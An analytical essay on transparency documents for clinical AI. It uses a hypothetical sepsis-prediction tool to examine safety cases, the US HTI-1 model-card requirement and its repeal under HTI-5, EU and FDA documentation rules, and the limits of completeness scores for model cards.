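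To interpret the false-alarm rate, Hospital B also needs to know how many of its patients have sepsis. Suppose the card says that the tool flags 10 percent of patients who do not have sepsis. If 10 of the hospital's 500 patients have sepsis, the tool will raise eight or nine correct flags and 49 false ones, so about six flags in seven will be wrong. If 50 of the 500 have sepsis, it will raise about 42 correct flags and 45 false ones, so nearly half will be right. Nurses would probably learn to ignore the tool in the first case and trust it in the second, even though the card would be identical.

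A model card cannot show that Hospital B's nurses will respond within an hour. The company could time the nurses at Hospital A and include the result in the card, which would be useful, but Hospital B may have half as many nurses on duty at night. The evidence has to come from Hospital B, for instance from staff rotas, a timed exercise on the wards, or a trial period in which the software logs how long nurses take to respond to each flag.

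Sujan and colleagues planned to collect evidence of this sort for the ambulance software that listens for cardiac arrest. Their protocol included a simulation to measure how long staff took to recognise an arrest and how long they took to act. The disappointing Danish trial is a good reason to run such tests.

The sub-claims about an outdated model divide in a similar way. Hospital B can compare hashes to check in a few seconds whether it has the right version. Noticing a decline in performance takes ongoing work from both parties, and under the NHS supplement they should agree on who monitors the model and who manages changes to it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a monitoring system for medical imaging that works across several hospitals. When the system detects a fall in performance, clinical administrators can review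 the cases and feed their findings back into the monitoring. Hospital B could do something simpler with its monthly count of sepsis cases that raised no flag, if someone has the authority to act when the count is high.

Even a complete argument would not settle whether 85 in 100 is good enough. Sujan and colleagues say that developers and regulators usually negotiate what "acceptably safe" means. They give the safety case the more modest aim of making the risks explicit. Hospital B would then at least know that it was accepting 15 missed flags in every 100 cases and relying on its nurses' rounds to catch them.

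### Criticisms of safety cases

An explicit safety argument can be of as little use as a neglected model card. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades. They had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and left many hazards unresolved.

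Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

The same trouble seems to appear in the health service. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues that DCB0129 and DCB0160 are the right instrument, but that organisations have reduced them to paperwork to satisfy procurement. This is one person's view, though it fits the focus groups' complaint that nobody checks compliance properly.

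In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a habit known as confirmation bias. She wants engineers to look for ways the system is unsafe. With the sepsis tool, they might ask whether it was simply responding to long notes, whereas someone defending it would cite the 85 cases it caught at Hospital A.

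One reply is to write the doubts into the argument. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask safety-case developers to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. The company could record the doubt about long notes beside its figure of 85 and test it by comparing patients whose notes are the same length. If it never ran the test, Hospital B would see an open question in the file. Festor and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they listed the uncertainties beside each of their four hazards. One uncertainty was that doctors have no clear threshold for low blood pressure.

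This makes confirmation bias easier to spot but doesn't remove it, because the company still chooses which doubts to record. Leveson's point is strongest against a safety case that a developer writes alone after the product is finished, when the company wants to ship it. It is weaker where hazard analysis comes first, as in AMLAS, because that analysis already requires developers to look for ways the system could hurt someone.

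She also points out that there is very little evidence that safety cases reduce harm, and this complaint is harder to answer. Industries that adopted them after disasters usually changed their inspections, training and rules at about the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. NHS England credits its two standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, but gives no figures for harm avoided. The focus groups' support deserves some weight because the participants knew the standards well, but many of them also made their living from this work.

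The reason for putting the safety argument first is therefore mostly logical, and it is a good one, because a test result cannot support a claim that nobody has made. But it doesn't show that a hospital with a safety case will harm fewer patients than one with a thorough model card and a sceptical head nurse.

Independent review is the other common remedy, but its value depends on the reviewer. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised. For the sepsis tool, the closest equivalent under the English standards is Hospital B's clinical safety officer. She doesn't work for the company, but her hospital may already have announced the purchase. Flashman writes that safety officers have never had the time, authority or protection the role needs.

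## Disclosure as a label for buyers, and the case against requiring it

Few hospitals have the staff to study a safety case for every product they are offered. A purchasing committee choosing among five sepsis tools needs a shorter document, in the same format for each tool, so that it can rule out the weak ones and decide what to ask the makers of the rest. People who think of disclosure documents as labels have this use in mind, and a label can serve it without proving that a tool is safe.

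In January 2025 the United States made a label of this kind compulsory for some clinical AI. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Both decisions came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the federal health department that runs the certification programme for patient-record software.

### The 31 source attributes

ONC created the label in its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024. The rule applied to developers of certified record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of US hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified products, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals rely on certification to take part in some Medicare programmes, so a vendor that gave it up would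 lose much of its market.

HTI-1 covered "predictive decision support interventions", ONC's term for software that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The sepsis tool fits this description, as does a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. For each such tool it supplied, the developer had to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, in nine groups.

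| Group | Number | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who funded it and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs or replaces a clinician's decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Uses that call for caution, and known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Which patients are in the training data, whether the inputs include facts such as race or age, and how well the data match the intended setting |
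| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to prevent worse results for some groups |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in the developer's own test data and in outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often anyone checks accuracy and fairness after installation, including on local data |
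| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Much of this overlaps with the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, and people on both sides of the dispute call the attributes a model card. The funding field is less usual. A hospital might read a recommendation for an expensive drug differently if it knew the drug's manufacturer had paid for the software.

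Developers had to write the descriptions in plain language and make them available "via direct display, drill down, or link out" (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). A nurse might therefore have to click through from a flag to find the card. Some fields, including those on external validation, applied only when the information existed. A developer that had never tested its tool outside the hospital that supplied the training data could comply by stating that no such test was available, which is useful information for a purchasing committee.

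HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* describes this risk management as a structured process for finding and reducing potential harms over a tool's life, covering validity, reliability, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. This duty was closer to a hazard log than anything on the card, because it required developers to look for ways the tool might hurt someone rather than only report what they already knew.

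Both duties applied only to tools that the record-software developer supplied as part of its own product. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the rule did not cover a customer's use of another company's tool, even if that tool drew on data from the certified software and sent its output back into the same screens. If Hospital B were in the United States and got the sepsis tool from its record vendor, it would receive the 31 attributes. It might receive nothing if it bought the same tool directly from its maker, even though the nurses would see an identical flag.

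### What a buyer can do with a label

Suppose a committee is comparing two sepsis tools. The first caught 85 of 100 cases at the hospital whose notes trained it, and nobody has tested it elsewhere. The second caught 78 of 100 at three hospitals that had no part in its development. Although the first looks better in a sales brochure, the external validation fields give the committee a reason to prefer the second, or at least to ask the first tool's maker for a trial on local patients.

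Buyers have needed this information before. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals had already installed. The model, from the large medical-records software company Epic, missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases among patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The two tools' scores may not be comparable, however, because HTI-1 fixed the headings under which developers reported performance but did not require them to use the same measure or the same definition of the disease. If the first company counted sepsis by billing codes and the second had doctors review each record, the figures of 85 and 78 describe different things. Nutrition labels are useful partly because every manufacturer measures a calorie the same way. The attributes were better for identifying what a company had neglected to do than for ranking products by score.

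The Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, developed a voluntary card for the same purpose. Like HTI-1's attributes, the card is often called a nutrition label. It has sections on a tool's uses, warnings and main performance figures. Any developer can fill one in, so the cards can also describe tools that HTI-1 did not cover. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed ending the federal requirement, reported that 36 health systems had used the coalition's cards, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents from the coalition's membership rated AI transparency as important.

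The number of adopters is the better evidence, since it suggests that some large hospitals want cards enough to use them without being required to. The survey is weak evidence because people who join an organisation that promotes trustworthy AI are likely to favour transparency, and a person can sincerely call a document important without reading it. When cards are voluntary, developers also decide whether to publish them, and the companies with the poorest results have the least reason to do so.

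### Documents written for a regulator

A regulator can read a much longer document than a purchasing committee can, and it can demand whatever is missing. It can also keep trade secrets confidential, so a company has less reason to withhold details of its methods. European law clearly separates documents for regulators from documents for buyers.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. The developer must then write technical documentation for national authorities and the outside bodies that assess the product, and give the hospital instructions for use. The technical documentation covers the design, the origin and labelling of the training data, the test reports (dated and signed by the people responsible), the risk management system, changes over the product's life and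 the plan for monitoring it in use. The developer must write it before the product goes on sale, keep it up to date, and make it available to the authorities for ten years. The instructions for use state the intended purpose, the accuracy, the foreseeable risks, the performance for particular groups of patients where appropriate, and the human oversight the system needs.

The instructions serve many of the same purposes as an American source-attribute card. The technical documentation is closer to TeMLM's private bundle, because it contains the detail an inspector needs to check the instructions. A hospital has no general right to read the technical documentation.

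As passed, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028. Under either date, the duties were not yet in force in December 2026, though Europe's older medical device law already requires a technical file and instructions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews software that counts as a medical device, makes a similar division in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. For its own reviewers, it recommends that companies describe how they gathered their data, how they developed and validated the model, and how they will monitor its performance. For users, it recommends clear labelling of the model's inputs, performance and limits, and it offers a sample model card as one way to present them. Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, explains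 how companies can get planned updates to a model approved in advance. FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

| Document | Main reader | What a hospital sees |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | Users of certified record software | All of it |
| EU technical documentation | Authorities and assessment bodies | Nothing by right |
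| EU instructions for use | Hospitals and other users | All of it |
| FDA application | FDA reviewers | A public summary |
| FDA device labelling | Users of the device | All of it |

*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, by Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh, cites a 2025 analysis of the public summaries for AI devices cleared through the FDA's most common route. Most of the summaries lacked details of the study design, the sample size or the mix of patients. The FDA may well have seen those details, but a hospital that trusts the clearance can't check the grounds for it. Much clinical AI never reaches the FDA, including some decision-support software and models that hospitals build for themselves.

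A label and a regulatory file therefore protect patients in different ways. A regulator can use the file to justify keeping a product off the market, but a label leaves buyers to judge the product, and their main power is to spend their money elsewhere.

### ONC's case against the requirement

On 29 December 2025, when the cards had been in hospitals for less than a year, ONC proposed to end the requirement. ONC (2025) cited a January 2025 executive order directing agencies to review rules hindering American leadership in AI, and gave four reasons of its own.

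The first is that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to use the cards while caring for patients. ONC took this from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the record-software developers that had to write the cards. The developers had an obvious interest in saying so, but they are probably right. A nurse who has just seen a sepsis flag needs to go to the patient, and reading about the training data would delay her.

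ONC then argued that the benefits had not appeared. It had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed any attribute. It had also found no evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. In 2024 it had forecast that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. It had assumed that hospitals would read the cards, choose more sensitive sepsis models as a result, and catch more cases. ONC now believed that its assumption about the cards' value to hospitals "was incorrect."

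That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Vendors and hospitals would hold the records of who opened a card, and they had little reason to publish them. Hospitals also take months to buy software, and researchers take longer to study the results, so one year was a short time to test a ten-year forecast. The lack of published evidence shows that the benefit was unproven. Still, ONC had imposed a cost based on a prediction, and it was entitled to ask whether the prediction was coming true.

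The third reason is fairness between companies. Developers of certified software had to disclose, while other companies selling similar AI did not. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable", and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat all such products alike. The two ways Hospital B might acquire the sepsis tool show that the complaint has substance. The risk to patients comes from the tool, so a rule that depends on who sells it makes little sense as a safety measure.

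Finally, developers had told ONC that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. The proposal's one specific example is that HTI-1 applied to predictive tools that used any item in a national list of standard health data, including some, such as telephone numbers, that a clinical model would hardly ever need. ONC proposed both to shorten the list and to remove the cards. Shortening the list would have eased that burden by itself, so the example does not show that ONC also needed to remove the cards.

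ONC also wanted to end the risk-management duty, but its first two reasons barely apply to it. A developer that finds and fixes hazards protects patients even if no nurse reads about it. The complaints about uneven treatment and cost do apply, but they would apply to almost any safety requirement that covered only part of a market.

### Replies from California and other commenters

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, answered the proposal point by point in a letter of 27 February 2026. His office had been asking hospitals about their decision-making software since August 2022. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how vendors had built their models, because the important information lay "behind proprietary walls." Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this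 affected bias.

These findings establish that hospitals lacked information, as the label view assumes, but they are weaker evidence about whether the cards supplied it. The inquiry began more than two years before the first card appeared, and the letter does not separate what hospitals reported before January 2025 from what they reported afterwards. It cites no hospital that rejected or switched off a tool because of a card.

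The letter does show what a card might reveal. It describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care, which researchers examined in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore cost less, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card stating that the algorithm predicts cost, rather than just "risk", would have given an alert buyer a reason to ask about this. The researchers found the bias by analysing patients' data, and a label cannot replace that kind of test.

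California responded to ONC's claim that clinicians can't use the cards by arguing that a bad form should be improved. It also conceded that inadequate or misleading cards would be hard to use, and pointed to a healthcare AI company that settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over false claims about its products. A dishonest company could also put a false figure on a card, but a figure in a standard field is easier to hold against the company later than a salesperson's remark.

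California responded to the objection about uneven treatment by arguing that nearly all hospitals use certified software, so standards for that software influence the whole industry even if they bind only part of it. It accused ONC of regulating by the "lowest common denominator." California's argument is a fair answer to the claim that partial coverage is useless, but it doesn't remove the unfairness to the covered companies. Only Congress or another agency could do that, by extending the duty to their competitors.

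The letter also raised the problem of extra work for hospitals. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a healthcare provider must make reasonable efforts to find out whether its decision-support tools use race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics as inputs. A source-attribute card supplied much of that information. Without one, each hospital must ask each vendor. If a hundred hospitals buy the sepsis tool, the company may have to answer a hundred different questionnaires, which could cost it more than keeping one card up to date.

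Other commenters disputed ONC's idea of who the cards were for. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on medicine and AI, reports that a large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued, as Craige does, that the real readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a nurse ever opens the card. But this argument doesn't answer ONC's second reason, because ONC had also looked for evidence that administrators used the cards and found none.

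### Craige's proposal for machine-readable cards

In August 2026, after the comment period had closed, Craige proposed keeping the attributes but changing their form. Regulators could require cards to be machine-readable, versioned and available through a standard application programming interface, which lets one program request data from another. Hospital committees, insurers and accrediting bodies could then check the cards continuously.

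Hospital B's computer might request the sepsis tool's card every night and alert the safety team if the version number had changed. If the developer had promised to revalidate the tool every six months and the last recorded validation was eight months old, the computer would report revalidation as overdue. A hospital with 60 predictive tools could monitor them all this way, and its staff would read a card only when the computer flagged it.

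This is a practical answer to the complaint that people have no time for cards. It also makes the label more like TeMLM's versioned, machine-readable documents. Craige's other reason for leaving the work with developers is that they control the model and already have most of the facts, so he thinks they should bear the cost.

However, Craige overstates the case when he writes that hospitals could "verify" the attributes through such a channel. Like TeMLM's automated checks, a nightly request can expose a missing entry, an old date or a contradiction between two fields, but not a false figure that the developer entered. A hospital would need its own test results to catch that. The plan would also add technical work for developers who already found the cards a burden, and by itself it would not extend the duty to companies outside the certification programme. Craige runs a company and may have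 a commercial interest in how hospitals govern AI, though his proposal can be judged without knowing that.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC released its final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes ONC as having "significantly scaled back its approach." However, ONC did not scale back its plan for AI disclosure.

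Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists what goes:

- the duty to support and display source attributes for predictive tools
- the duty to manage the risks of those tools
- the related duty to keep reviewing and updating both the risk practices and the attributes.

All three remain in force until 28 December 2026. The rule does not forbid cards, so developers may keep publishing them and hospitals may require them in contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them, and to require a new set of attributes with every model update. A large hospital group could probably get such a clause, but a small rural hospital with one record vendor and no lawyer who knows about AI might not.

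The $1.55 billion saving that the health department announced is for the whole rule. It is the present value, at a 7 percent discount rate, of saving $108.1 million every year from 2027, with no end date. It covers all the removed and revised criteria, many of which concern older technology unrelated to AI. The share that comes from ending the cards must be smaller, so the total can't be used to show what the cards cost. Comparing it with the $3 billion that ONC once hoped to save on sepsis would also be misleading, because that was an upper estimate over ten years for a single disease.

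In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and so give hospitals more choice. That would be a real benefit, but hospitals would gain less from it if they couldn't tell the products apart, and the label's purpose was to help buyers do so.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The last reason has more weight in the final decision than in the proposal, and it is the least convincing. Many decision-support tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review. That leaves only the nondiscrimination rule, which puts the duty on the hospital, and the hospital will now have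 to ask the vendor for the facts.

The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms, writing that several of the changes would help both developers and healthcare providers, but it did not mention the cards.

### What each side would accept as proof

ONC had looked for signs that staff had used the attributes, cases in which the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients, and published research showing that the cards helped hospitals evaluate and use AI better. Hospitals and vendors could produce such evidence. For example, a hospital that turned down a sepsis tool after reading its card could publish the committee's minutes, and a vendor could count how often administrators open the page.

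The defenders argued mainly that disclosure was needed. California cited hospitals' accounts of what they could not find out, and presented the coalition's survey and pilot as signs of demand. Craige pointed to gaps in the FDA's oversight. This evidence can show that hospitals want information, but they might still make the same purchases once they had it. Neither California nor Craige said what result would persuade them to drop the requirement. A reasonable one would be a finding that hospitals can get equally good information without it, through contracts or the coalition's voluntary card.

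Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in Texas in which AI software approved 62 percent of requests for treatment. The figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the cases, so they reversed more than half of the software's decisions not to approve. The public learned this because the government kept records and a campaign group obtained them through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic notes that the vendors earned part of their pay from savings on denied requests, and a label with a funding field might have warned a buyer about that incentive. But no developer could have printed the reversal rate on a label before the pilot began, because the rate came from records of use.

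The two sides also disagree about who has to produce the evidence. ONC expects supporters of a requirement to keep justifying it, while California wants ONC to show that the requirement has failed before removing it. ONC's case would be more persuasive if the cards had been in use longer or if ONC had a separate figure for their cost. Even a few examples of hospitals that avoided a bad tool by reading a card would strengthen California's case.

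When the requirement ends, researchers could study whether the cards affect hospitals' decisions. From 28 December some vendors will presumably keep publishing cards and others will stop, so researchers could compare how often hospitals test, reject or switch off each group's products. They would have to allow for the likelihood that the vendors who keep publishing are the ones with good results to report. A cleaner design would ask purchasing committees to choose from the same set of products, give some committees the cards and others only sales material, and compare their choices.

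## What a completeness score measures

Somebody has to check that each model card is finished, whether a rule requires the cards or vendors publish them by choice. The easiest way is to count the filled fields, which a computer can do.

### The formula

Imanov and colleagues define completeness, *C*, as the share of mandatory fields in the datasheet and the model card that hold a value and a version stamp:

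*C* = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of mandatory fields. Each *I* is 1 if its field contains an entry with a version stamp, and 0 otherwise. If the sepsis company enters a decision threshold without a stamp, that field counts as blank.

Suppose the company must fill in 50 fields. Leaving one blank gives a score of 49/50, or 0.98, while filling in all 50 gives 1.00 even if one entry is false. The false entry could easily do more harm. If the definition of a sepsis case were missing, Hospital B would ask about it, but a false statement that two doctors had reviewed every case would reassure the hospital even though the labels came from the billing office.

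The formula also gives every field the same weight, so a missing licence term and a missing definition of sepsis each lower the score by 0.02. Imanov and colleagues ask developers to publish a list of the missing fields beside the score, because one missing field can matter more than a small drop in *C*.

The release thresholds are described only as conservative, but there is a good reason to set the completeness threshold at 100 percent. At 95 percent, the company could choose two of its 50 fields to leave blank and still pass. With a 100 percent threshold, however, a buyer learns from the score only that the product passed. The score is more useful to the developer, who can see that a fall from 1.00 to 0.94 between two versions means three entries have gone missing.

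Scores from different templates are hard to compare. The radiotherapy card by Barragán-Montero and colleagues has 131 required fields, so one blank would lower its score only to 0.992. Imanov and colleagues want two teams that measure the same version to get comparable values, but their paper gives only examples of the mandatory fields. Two teams could therefore choose different fields and get different scores for the same documents.

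### The TeMLM paper as a test case

The paper that proposes the score is a convenient test of it, since the people who wrote it should know the method best. Its worked example, on computer-generated notes, contains several errors and gaps that a completeness check would miss.

Imanov and colleagues report leakage, the overlap between training and test data, in two tables. One table gives the share of training notes that have a near-copy in the validation or test data, and the other gives the share of test notes with a near-copy. Both list the same four figures, falling from 6.20 percent at the loosest definition of a near-copy to 0.20 percent at the strictest. The dataset has 348,600 training notes and 74,700 test notes, so 6.20 percent is about 21,600 notes in the first table and 4,600 in the second. The two measures could agree by chance at one level of similarity, but they are very unlikely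 to agree at all four.

The paper also states that the model looks for ten types of identifier but lists only nine: names, professions, locations, ages, dates, contact details, ID numbers, hospitals and devices. A reader can't tell whether the tenth type is missing from the list or from the model.

Imanov and colleagues defend their approach against the charge of "transparency theater" by saying that they require figures on how closely human labellers agree. The chart they cite for this instead shows how well four models find identifiers. A model can match a set of labels closely even if the people who made them often disagreed. There may have been no human labellers here, since a program wrote the notes and inserted the identifiers.

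The paper describes the model's scores as placeholders, including its 0.984 for finding identifiers, where 1 is perfect. If someone copied that number into a model card without the warning, the field would be filled in but no test would support it. The results also lack the confidence intervals that the TeMLM card requires for the main performance figures.

A completeness check would pass the two leakage tables, the list of nine identifiers, the wrong chart and the placeholder scores, because each of those fields is filled in. It would catch the missing confidence intervals only if the template had a separate field for them.

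None of this put a patient at risk, and slips like these are common in preprints. Some of TeMLM's other checks would handle them better than the completeness score does. A script that recomputed the leakage rates would have to use one definition, and one that reran the tests would replace the placeholders with real results. But the completeness score is the easiest check to automate and the most likely to end up on a dashboard.

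### Audits of real products

Researchers have made similar counts for products already on the market, mostly using the public summaries that the FDA releases when it authorises a device. In 2025, one team scored 1,012 of these summaries on 17 categories of information about the model's development and performance. The summaries covered AI devices reviewed up to December 2024, and their average score was 3.3 out of 17. Scores rose by 0.88 points after the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021. Nearly half the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported performance figures.

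Newer work suggests that the improvement has stalled. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 519 summaries from 2021 to 2025, counted how many principles of trustworthy AI each one supported with evidence, and classed those with at least three as more transparent. Later summaries were no more likely to reach that level than earlier ones (odds ratio per year 1.02, 95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19). The two audits used different scales, but together they are consistent with a small rise around 2021 and little change since.

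An average score doesn't show which facts are missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 691 devices cleared by 2023 and found that 47 percent of the summaries gave the study's sample size, but under 5 percent described the patients' demographics. Hospital B, whose patients are older than Hospital A's, would need the demographics more than the sample size.

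The FDA does not require makers of veterinary devices to get clearance before selling them, so veterinary AI shows what companies disclose under less regulatory pressure. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure in commercial veterinary artificial intelligence* (Brundage, 2026) scored the public documents of 71 veterinary AI products on a 25-point scheme adapted partly from FDA guidelines. The mean score was 6.4 percent.

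Earlier audits in Europe found similar gaps. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a review by van Leeuwen and colleagues of 100 AI products approved for sale in Europe, of which only 36 had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance. In 2024, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* gave 14 products scores from 6.4 to 60.9 percent on a survey about their intended use, development, ethics, validation and deployment. Public documents described the software's inputs and outputs for all 14 products, but explained how people had labelled the training data for only three. The four products with no scientific publications had the lowest scores, so the survey may partly have measured whether a company publishes papers.

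Model documentation written for hospitals did somewhat better in an older study described in Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark*. The documentation met barely 40 percent of 220 recommendations drawn from 15 reporting guidelines, and was weakest on evidence that the models were fair, reliable and useful. *AI Transparency Atlas* automated completeness scoring for AI in general. Its software gathers public documentation, including model cards, and scores it by consensus among several language models, which makes it cheap to check hundreds of models repeatedly.

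These percentages can't be ranked against one another, because each audit chose its own questions. Human scorers may also disagree on the answers. Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite a study in which six researchers used two standard checklists to score the same ten radiotherapy papers, and agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Vague wording and questions that asked several things at once partly caused the disagreement. TeMLM's formula avoids most of this problem because it checks whether boxes are empty, which two people will nearly always agree on, but it measures almost nothing about the contents.

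### What a blank field tells a reader

The best defence of the score is that a blank field is informative, even if a filled one proves little. Someone at Hospital B who sees that the company has left out its definition of sepsis knows to ask for it at the next meeting. If the company can't answer, the hospital has learned something important before any patient is involved.

An item can be blank for several reasons. The company may not have done the work, may have done it badly, or may regard the details as a trade secret. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness with Three Medical AI Tools* (2022) reports anecdotal evidence that business constraints were a major obstacle to disclosure. The FDA may also have seen evidence that isn't in its public summary. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested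 on patient outcomes* (2026) that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean that regulators did a poor job.

A completeness score gives the same credit to a developer that reports a clinical study and to one that states it did none. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that the public documents reported a clinical study for about half of the devices and explicitly stated for another quarter that none had been done. The documents for the remaining devices did not say whether there had been a study. The score should credit developers who disclose that they did no study, because they have been candid and the disclosure is more useful to readers than an omission.

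A blank field is also informative only while developers are free to leave it blank. Once a release depends on a score of 100 percent, a busy employee has an incentive to type something into the last empty box. "Validated internally on representative data" would fill the validation field for the sepsis tool without giving Hospital B any useful information. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The problem affects the audits of FDA summaries less, because the companies were not writing to earn a high score, as they would be if release required a perfect one.

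Developers can also raise a score by shortening the list of required fields. Companies that reviewed a late draft of the radiotherapy card asked for changes to protect trade secrets and avoid publishing personal contact details. The card's makers voted to make the contact fields and some fields about the model's design optional, but kept key details of the training data mandatory. The compromise seems reasonable, but it means that a company could go from an incomplete card to a complete one without disclosing anything new.

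### Weights and spot checks

One possible fix is to weight the fields by the hazards they bear on. Suppose five of the sepsis tool's 50 fields, including the definition of a case and the performance by age group, support claims about missed cases. If each of these five has a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 1, the weights total 70. Leaving one of the five blank lowers the score to 65/70, or 0.93, while leaving one of the others blank lowers it only to 69/70, or 0.99. Without weighting, the score would be 0.98 in both cases.

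Someone would have to choose the weights, using a hazard analysis that TeMLM lacks. In *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device software*, Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025) propose a score that might help a regulator decide how much to demand of each product. But the score applies to a device as a whole, so it would not show which field in a document matters most.

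Weighting may also change less than its supporters expect. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) scored products on how many clinical tasks they covered and reached the same main conclusions with several sets of weights. Under TeMLM's own rule, weights would not affect release, because any blank blocks it. Weights would help a hospital compare unfinished documents, but a false entry would still receive full credit.

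Another option is to score what the entries contain. The 2022 pilot scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the developer had provided the information, then used a second scale of the same kind for whether the answer met criteria for trustworthy AI. If the sepsis company stated that it had tested the tool only at Hospital A, it might get 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. This separates candour from quality, which the TeMLM formula cannot do. However, scorers can again disagree, and they may still have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

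Spot checks, in which an auditor traces some of the entries to the underlying records, test for falsehood more directly. If one of the 50 entries is false and the auditor checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is only 20 percent. If five are false, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 69 percent. Random checks are therefore more likely to expose a careless company than to find a single important error. It would be better to check all the fields tied to serious hazards and a random few of the rest. For the sepsis tool, the auditor would then check all five such fields, including the definition of a case.

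Such checks need access to private records, but outsiders can do an easier version by comparing public documents with one another. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with what the FDA had cleared them for. A device scored 1 if the two agreed, 0.5 if the match was debatable and 0 if they conflicted. A conflict reveals a problem that counting filled fields would miss, although agreement doesn't prove that a claim is true.

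### Whether scores predict failures

Completeness scores would deserve more trust if products with low scores later failed more often. Nobody appears to have tested this for a whole score, but two studies of FDA-authorised devices each examined one important item, the evidence from testing, and whether the manufacturer later recalled the device.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled at least once. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. But the study relied on public summaries and had only three categories: no validation, a test on past data, and a trial on new patients. It therefore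 can't show whether a summary that leaves out validation is a worse sign than one that states nobody had tested the device.

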